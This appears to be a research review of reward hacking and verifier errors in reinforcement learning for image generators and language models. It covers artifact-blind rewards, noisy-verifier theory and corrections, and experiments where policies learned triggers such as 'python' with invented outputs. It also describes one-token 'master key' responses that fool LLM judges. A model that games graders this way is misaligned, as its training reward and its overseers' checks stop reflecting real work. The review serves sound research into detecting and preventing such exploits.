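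In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images as tokens, with three reward sources. HPS, a preference model, led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, while scores for matching the prompt fell. The detector Grounding DINO and a fine-tuned judge called ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the images were still over-saturated.

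Every reward also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one containing artifacts for the same prompt, and scored them with various reward models. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Artifact image higher | Clean image higher when scores differed |
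|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5% |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68.2% |
| Aesthetic Score (visual appeal) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6% |
| Grounding DINO (detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 78.0% |
| ORM (judge) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 73.6% |
| UnifiedReward (judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 78.2% |

The detector and the judges rarely scored the damaged image higher, but they often gave both images the same score. An image of a person with three arms still contains a person, so a detector that only looks for a person doesn't mark it down. Under GRPO, these rewards mostly fail to discourage artifacts. HPS always gave the two images different scores, but it scored the undamaged image higher only slightly more often than chance. Aesthetic Score rated the damaged image higher more often than not.

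Rewarding text recognition alone has a narrower effect. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way, and its text-rendering score rose from 0.476 to 0.962. Its scores on two tests of following the prompt barely changed, and its score on a newer version of HPS fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.290.

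### An added penalty for artifacts

Hong and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal with an extra reward, ArtifactReward. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. An automatic procedure uses about 200 labelled examples to rewrite the question until the answers best separate clean images from damaged ones, without retraining the model.

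ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. These pairs may overlap with the examples used to tune the question, in which case that figure overstates its accuracy. Training is a more useful test, so the table shows the scores GPT-4o gave on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, before and after adding the penalty to each reward.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
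|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |

The penalty improved realism in every row, most for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS. But it lowered the aesthetic scores of the HPS models, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colour.

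Compared with its starting point, the smaller model became more realistic under every reward, even without the penalty. Only the larger model, which started out better, lost realism under HPS and the detector. This suggests that an imperfect reward can still improve a weak image generator overall, but becomes harmful once the generator has less to gain from it.

ArtifactReward is itself a vision-language judge, so a policy could learn to exploit it too. Because a different company built GPT-4o, its scores offer some protection against mistaking such exploitation for progress, but human ratings would be better evidence.

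### Scenes that a program can check

Li and colleagues avoid learned judges by restricting what the policy draws. Their prompts ask for coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. A prompt generator places shapes at random, lists the constraints that the scene satisfies, and writes a prompt from some of them. Every prompt is therefore possible to satisfy, and developers can produce as many as they need at any level of difficulty.

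To check an image, the program finds the pixels of each colour, groups connected pixels into objects and classifies each object's shape from its outline. Short functions then test the constraints. For "left of", the function compares the average horizontal positions of the two groups and requires a minimum gap. If the required gap is 20 pixels and the actual gap is 10, the constraint fails but earns half credit during training. The reward is a weighted sum of these credits, reduced by a penalty factor so that an image can't score well by meeting one easy constraint and failing the rest.

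Such a program applies its definitions exactly, but those definitions may not match what a person would mean. Suppose the red circles are at horizontal positions 10, 10 and 100, and the blue squares are at 60 and 80. The average positions are 40 and 70, so the "left of" check passes, even though one circle is to the right of both squares.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on easy scenes alone raised the share of test scenes that met every constraint from 2.8% to 28.3%. Training on scenes as complex as those in the test raised it to 46.6%. Training on easy scenes mainly made the policy more reliable at meeting individual constraints, and it needed complex scenes to learn to meet many at once.

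Training on coloured shapes also improved images for ordinary prompts. The policy trained on easy scenes improved from 0.616 to 0.729 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Most of the gain came from position and counting. A policy trained with a reward based on prompts about real objects reached 0.688. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred the shape-trained policy's images to the original model's 71.6% of the time.

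The narrow training on synthetic scenes lowered aesthetic scores slightly, and in one example the policy drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading. Combining the synthetic scenes with the reward for real objects restored the shading and raised all ten other measures above those of the real-object reward alone. People preferred the mixture to that reward alone at a modest rate of 58.6%. When the total number of prompts was fixed, adding shapes to text-recognition training lowered the text score from 0.962 to 0.941, because the policy saw fewer text prompts.

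An exact program can't determine whether a face looks natural or a hand has the right number of fingers. It is probably best used as one part of a larger reward, to train counting and layout without adding another learned reward model that the policy could exploit.

### Sub-questions and vetoes

Real prompts need a broader reward. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, started with a preference model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two models. When they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore, a public preference model.

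They added a checklist for each prompt, averaging about 18 questions, and used the share answered "yes" as a graded score. For a watercolour of two cats on a red sofa, a vision-language judge might check whether there is a sofa, whether it is red, whether there are cats, whether there are exactly two, whether they are on the sofa and whether the style is watercolour. An image with a blue sofa but everything else right would score 5/6, whereas a single overall verdict would reject it.

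The questions form a tree, and the judge skips any that no longer apply. If the score counts only the questions that the judge answers, leaving out an object can raise it. An image with a blue sofa and the cats beside it would score 4/6, or 0.67. If the policy left out the sofa, two questions would no longer apply and the score would be 3/4, or 0.75.

A separate list of questions penalises unrequested additions. It applies only when another model has classified the prompt as strict, because an extra figure is a legitimate choice for a looser prompt such as "a country road in an Impressionist style". Two authors labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and the model's classifications matched theirs 89.5% of the time.

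The most distinctive part of the method deals with failures the team had already seen in training. One was unrequested garbled text, which a judge can recognise in a single image. Another was a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This is harder to judge from one image, so the judge compares the policy's image with one the original model made for the same prompt.

If the judge detects such a failure, the system removes any positive preference score but keeps a negative one. An image that scores +1.5 for preference and +0.5 for following the prompt would then total 0.5 instead of 2.0. The system adds no reward for avoiding the failure, so the policy can't raise its reward above that of an ordinary clean image by optimizing for the judge's verdict. It could still gain by producing failures that the judge misses, and new kinds of failure would go undetected until someone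 wrote questions for them.

In blind comparisons by Arena's users, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202 and the original 1,133. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Ideogram-4, a stronger starting model, gained only 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 points on the trained model's score. The recipe also averages the weights of separately trained policies, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the vetoes.

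The human votes are better evidence than another model's ratings, but they aren't fully independent of the training. Most of Ban's team work for the company that runs Arena, and they trained their preference model on votes from the same site. The result shows that the policy improved by the standards of Arena's voters, whose preferences it had been trained to satisfy.

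## What do a verifier's mistakes do to training?

Every kind of verifier makes mistakes, but two verifiers with the same error rate can affect the policy very differently. Random errors mostly slow training. An error that the policy can learn to trigger may halt progress or destroy skills the model already had, even if the error is rare at the start.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong response with probability $a$ (its false-positive rate) and rejects each correct one with probability $b$ (its false-negative rate), whatever the response contains. Let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response earns $a$ on average and a correct one earns $1-b$, so the expected training reward is

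$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, r^*$$

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong responses at rate $a$ and rejects correct ones at rate $b$. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant $a$ and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1 - a - b$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

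In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured two verifiers on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based verifier accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so its $J$ is 0.90. The model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ is 0.50.

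$J$ fully describes the loss of signal in Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and verifier errors change that too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the signal in GRPO shrinks by $J$ times the standard deviation of the true rewards, divided by that of the training rewards. With the MATH-500 error rates and large groups, the share of a perfect verifier's signal that remains is:

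| Share of the policy's responses that are correct | Rule ($J$ = 0.90) | Model ($J$ = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.28 |

False negatives do the most harm on easy questions and false positives on hard ones. On a hard question, where nearly every response is wrong, a perfect verifier gives the rare correct response a very large advantage. If the verifier also accepts a third of the wrong responses, they get the same advantage as the correct one, and that advantage is much smaller.

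Precision can be low on hard questions even when $J$ is close to 1. A verifier that accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.98, but if the policy succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, about two in three accepted responses are wrong. About 21% of groups of eight responses contain an accepted response, and 64% of those groups contain no correct one. This is less harmful if the errors are random, because the reward goes to a different wrong response each time, while correct responses always earn it. If the verifier kept accepting the same kind of wrong response, the policy could learn to produce it.

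### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where random errors lead in a long run. They treat the policy's possible solutions to a question as a few recurring types, each correct or wrong, and follow the total probability $p$ of the wrong ones. With one type of each, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

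where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the training rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong solutions gradually disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong solutions take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, errors change the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

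Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks reproduced the change of direction at zero. But training runs are finite, so a policy that learns more slowly ends with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that at a $J$ of 0.3 the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The larger loss from false positives fits the table above, since these tasks were hard for the policy.

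The theory also implies that doubling the number of steps won't always be enough. Late in training, $p$ falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a correct response, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes rejects one. And training can't improve a policy that never produces a correct solution, because there is nothing for the verifier to reward.

With a KL penalty, verifier errors can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that if the reference model stays fixed, training settles at a lower accuracy than with a perfect verifier, though still above the starting model's.

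*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more compute closes the accuracy gap. The researchers planted errors while training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and increased the number of responses per question. The gap persisted despite much more compute, but this is only indirect evidence against the theory, which concerns the number of training steps. Results are also mixed for tests that naturally let some wrong answers pass. In Zhang's experiments, $J$ was positive and false positives didn't grow, but their share fell in only one of three model families.

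### How much noise is too much?

Two groups of researchers have reported that training can tolerate a high rate of verifier errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP exercises while deliberately corrupting the test results. In the main experiment, each time an exercise came up, they inverted the results for the whole group of responses with a set probability. The average reward on 90 other exercises stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0 when they inverted up to 20% of groups, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than most of these differences. At 20%, the interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean result to 1.8 above it.

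Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions with PPO and inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without inversions. The low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning to answer in a form that the checker could read, which may tolerate more errors in feedback than learning mathematics does. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had inverted rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee even slow learning in practice.

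Inverting a whole group is a comparatively mild kind of error. It turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

If the verifier inverts all the rewards in 20% of groups, the policy still gets 60% of the clean signal on average, and responses of equal quality still get equal advantages. If it misjudges only one response in a group, that response gets the wrong advantage and the other advantages change too. Qwen3-8B finished at 88.4 in clean runs. With 10% noise, it finished at 88.3 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, 86.3 when they inverted single responses and 85.2 when they inverted single test results. The experiments with single responses and tests had only two runs each.

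The setup also penalized every response without a proper code block, even at the highest noise levels. Early responses often hit the length limit before finishing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to give an answer at all.

Real judges don't make random errors, and the choice of judge mattered far more than these noise levels. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model that predicted test results instead of running the tests. The policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0 for the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4, and the policy's score later fell to 65.2 while the scores the judge gave it rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge was used in only one run and scored a different policy's responses,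 so the experiment can't isolate the effect of precision.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes the same error every time the question comes up. The checker rejects every correct response to that question, so $b = 1$ and $J = 1 - a - 1 = -a$, where $a$ is the share of wrong responses that match the reference. So $J$ can be negative on that question even if its average across questions is high.

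Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started with a dataset that other researchers had built by using Qwen2.5-Math-7B's supposedly wrong answers as references. But 8 of the 20 answers they sampled were correct, either because the question had several valid answers or because the checker hadn't recognised an equivalent form, a known weakness of rule-based checkers. They used GPT-5 Pro, Math-Verify and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 questions with incorrect references.

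When trained on incorrect references instead of correct ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from AMC, an easier competition. Yet its average training reward was 149% higher, because the model already tended to make the mistakes that the incorrect references rewarded.

The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. At 50%, GRPO variants designed for greater stability finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct references. These gaps are fairly close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues' Qwen policy lost with 40% of questions inverted, so the papers' results at comparable noise levels differ less than their titles do.

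Differences in the kind of error largely explain the remaining conflict. Inverted rewards give all wrong answers to a question the same credit, while a wrong reference answer taken from the model's own output rewards one mistake the model already tends to make. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a reference answer influences training only if the model can produce a matching response.

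References chosen at random did the most harm in Zhu and Kang's experiments, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. By the account above, they should do little harm, since the policy will seldom match them. The few accidental matches may be responsible. In a group of 16, a single accepted response gets an advantage of +3.87, and with random references that response would almost always be wrong.

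Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the most relevant of their results for a developer deciding whether to pay for better data, because the errors were not introduced for the experiment.

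### Planting errors that the policy can trigger

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as a word or a format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can't learn to cause random ones.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of mistake to an otherwise perfect verifier. The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from another developer, for 500 steps with four responses per question. The table shows the percentage of single attempts at new sums that were correct.

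| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that contain `\[`, a LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
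| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct responses. The policy can avoid systematic false negatives by changing its style. In an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that confused the language detector, and both then improved at the sums. If a verifier rejects every response on some subject, however, changing style does not help, and the policy learns nothing about that subject.

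Because the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was accepting almost every response by about step 50. Responses within most groups then received identical rewards, so the policy stopped improving. The policy kept what it had learned, because a nearly correct answer takes much the same work as a correct one.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they led the policy to write different kinds of answers. With "Certainly", it began with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output. In one example, the correct total was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.05.

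Qwen could still solve most of the sums after the plateau, but almost none after the collapse. Before training, it solved 86.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. This rose to 90.0% after training with "Certainly", which led to the plateau, and fell to 4.0% after training with "python", which led to the collapse.

### Why some triggers spread

The theory of random errors would not predict a collapse in the "python" run. The verifier accepted every correct response, so $b$ was zero and $J = 1 - a$ could not be negative. But the theory assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. Suppose ordinary working gives the right answer 30% of the time and the Python style almost never does. The verifier then rewards 30% of the attempts that use ordinary working and all of those in the Python style, so training moves the policy towards the Python style.

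To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties before training. One was how often the trigger appeared in the model's responses. The other, which they call conditional advantage, was the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier:

$$C = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses containing the trigger, and $A^*_1, \dots, A^*_n$ are their advantages according to the true reward. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. The researchers then trained a separate OLMo policy for each of 51 three-word phrases, including these four:

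| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that tended to appear in good responses spread along with correct working and led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases that tended to appear in bad responses led to collapse if they were common. For example, the policy trained with "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. If such phrases were rare, they tended to disappear, apparently because the policy earned most of its early rewards by answering correctly in a style that didn't include them.

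How much a verifier's mistakes harm training can therefore depend on the model. When Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the "python" error had no effect because the model never wrote the word. Accepting approximate answers had caused only a plateau in the other models, but it made this one collapse with most of the margins they tried.

A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse policy. In another experiment, the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Making the trigger "python" less reliable helped. When it worked 80% of the time, the policies improved slowly instead of collapsing completely, and when it worked half the time, they didn't exploit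 it.

The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but all of these runs used simple arithmetic and errors that the researchers chose. Policies have found comparable triggers in verifiers with naturally occurring errors, such as the "{" that a fine-tuned judge wrongly accepted, but nobody has shown that these two measurements can predict such cases.

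Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for a verifier that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which training would have to move the model's parameters to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. At any given moment, that share grows if

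$$(s_H - s_G) \cdot (s_G - s_N) + q \, \lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it is larger when accepted errors are already common, so their spread is self-reinforcing. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If the first term is negative and large enough, learning to answer correctly eliminates the accepted errors, as seems to have happened with "let me verify".

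### How much does a perfect verifier help?

The training record alone can't show that a policy is being rewarded for errors. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the verifier gives identical verdicts. Every accepted response is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. The policy gets the same rewards in both cases and changes in the same way, so the records are identical. Telling the cases apart requires other information about correctness, such as human checks on a sample of the accepted responses.

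Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps to test how much outside information a policy needs. For errors that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten removed most of the harm. For the "python" error, the same rate only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier on every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, which both verifiers accepted. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and no longer influenced the policy, so all the useful training came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

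Expensive checks on a small share of steps could therefore get a stalled run improving again. They protect less well against collapse, and developers seldom know in advance whether a verifier's errors will cause a stall or a collapse.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can try to undo the errors mathematically, by replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

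For the model verifier measured on MATH-500, the reward for an acceptance becomes +1.32 and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.67. A correct response then receives 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.336 × 1.32 − 0.664 × 0.67 ≈ 0, the same averages as with a perfect verifier.

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which changes the weight of each response in the update and requires only $b$. One such weighting gives accepted responses a weight of $b$ and rejected ones $-(1-b)$. Correct responses then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones $-J$, so the average update still points in the right direction. They report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that learning was faster and more stable under heavy noise with the forward one. To estimate $b$ during training, they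 use a small language model to recheck some of the rule's rejections.

The backward correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both. In Dr. GRPO, only the subtraction cancels, so the correction multiplies the reward's part of the update by $1/J$. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If there is a KL penalty, the correction restores the balance between the penalty and the reward.

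El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction in Dr. GRPO with planted errors and with real reward models:

| Policy and task | Source of errors | $J$ | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Planted | 0.50 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Planted | 0.70 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
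| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains are consistent, but the correction may do more than remove errors. In the second row, the corrected policy scored higher than the 65.7% that the same model reached when trained with a perfect verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which limits overfitting. A larger effective learning rate would be a simpler explanation.

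For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation of the rewards would be without verifier errors. This raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another, but these differences could be due to chance. When they applied only the backward correction, which should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with the first reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the second. By their own argument, the fall can only be variation between equivalent runs, although they take it as evidence that their adjustment is needed.

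Corrections of this kind fail when errors aren't random. Zhu and Kang applied the forward correction, with the exact error rates, to a dataset in which half the references were wrong, and it did no better overall than ordinary GRPO. It also didn't consistently improve results on the uncorrected database examples. A single pair of error rates can't correct a dataset in which $J$ is positive on some questions and negative on others.

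Another problem is that a policy changes the rates as it learns to trigger errors. In the "python" run, few wrong responses passed at first and nearly all of them did later, so rates measured before training would soon have been useless. As $a$ approaches 1, $J$ approaches zero and the backward correction divides by a number close to zero. The measured rates can also be unrepresentative from the start. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated theirs partly from correct answers that they had made wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs, and these errors may not resemble the policy's own mistakes.

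### Why did bad rewards improve Qwen models?

Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was unrelated to correctness or favoured wrong answers. Zhu and Kang reported that training with reference answers that were supposedly all wrong raised MATH-500 scores by up to 24 points, to within 5 points of the scores from training with correct ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory of random errors, in which a reward with a $J$ of zero gives the policy no direction.

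Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the models had learned useful ways of reasoning in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning could bring them out. This could happen through clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often, but the limits affect common and rare tokens differently. With an upper limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token that starts at a probability of 0.05 once it passes 0.06, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. The upper limit therefore favours what the policy already tends to write. The title of a paper by Park and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Kang, states that the upper limit makes outputs less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied, so the net effect may depend on the settings.

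A model can become much more accurate without learning anything if it picks likely tokens more often. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 53.3%.

Zhu and Kang explain this result by saying that some of the supposedly wrong references in Shao and colleagues' dataset were correct. They removed these references, which made up 16.4%. A policy trained on the cleaned data did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points, when both had several attempts at each. Both findings suggest that the policy became more consistent at presenting answers but no better at mathematics.

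Their criticism is strong for wrong references, but it doesn't settle whether random rewards work. Rewards assigned by coin toss don't use reference answers, so correct answers can't have leaked into them. Zhu and Kang did test random references, which lowered accuracy, but these reward a response only when it happens to match an arbitrary number, while a coin toss for each response rewards about half of them.

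Another possible cause is that some benchmarks were already in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's earlier training data, as Gupta and Joshi warn they may have been. The results would look the same whether training brought out memorised answers or a skill. To limit this risk, Zhu and Kang included competition problems published after the model's last update.

Random rewards don't reliably help even Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing in Lv and colleagues' experiment when half of the questions had inverted rewards. Qwen2.5-3B also learned nothing in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment when $J$ was zero. The original gains therefore probably depended on the particular model, benchmark and training settings. If a new reward improves a Qwen mathematics model, a developer can check for the same effect by training another copy with a reward for format alone, and by repeating the experiment with a model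 from a different family.

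## How do models learn to game their verifiers?

The researchers chose the verifier's flaw in the experiments with planted triggers, but in ordinary training the policy finds flaws through the same updates that teach it to solve problems. It doesn't need any knowledge of the verifier. When it samples a wrong response that the verifier happens to accept, that response scores above the others in its group, so the update makes similar responses more likely. The policy then samples these responses and earns rewards for them more often, until they make up most of its output.

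### When does a flaw spread?

To learn to game a verifier, the policy first has to sample a response that exploits a flaw in it. A response with a probability of one in a million would appear about five times in the 5.3 million responses sampled to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but a small experiment with 8,000 responses would have less than a 1% chance of producing it. The response also has to score above its group's average, which it can't do if every other response passes too. Finally, the same trick has to work on many questions, because otherwise the updates don't accumulate. The gaps in MBPP's tests didn't meet this last condition because each was specific to one exercise.

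A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a trick always passes, honest attempts pass with probability $q$, and the policy uses the trick in a share $h$ of its responses. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training changes that share at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \eta \, (1-q) \, h^2 (1-h)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. This has the same form as Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors. Because of the factor $h^2$, the trick spreads about 80 times as fast when it makes up 10% of responses as when it makes up 1%. A run can therefore look healthy for hundreds of steps before the training reward suddenly jumps. Because of the factor $1-q$, the trick spreads 19 times as fast when honest attempts pass 5% of the time as when they pass 95% of the time.

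The risk is highest when a policy is capable enough to produce a trick that fools the verifier but still fails most of its tasks. A weaker policy may be safe because it never samples the trick, and a stronger one because the trick would add little to its reward.

### A judge that rewarded an empty opening

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which the model learned to almost always give a generic opening instead of an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge each response against a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and most of the rest were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked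 about 90% of these responses correct.

This trick was easy to find. Many genuine solutions probably start with such a phrase, so the policy only had to stop there, and the same phrase worked on nearly every question.

Zhao and colleagues call such responses master keys. They tested ten of them, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses.

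| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
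| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

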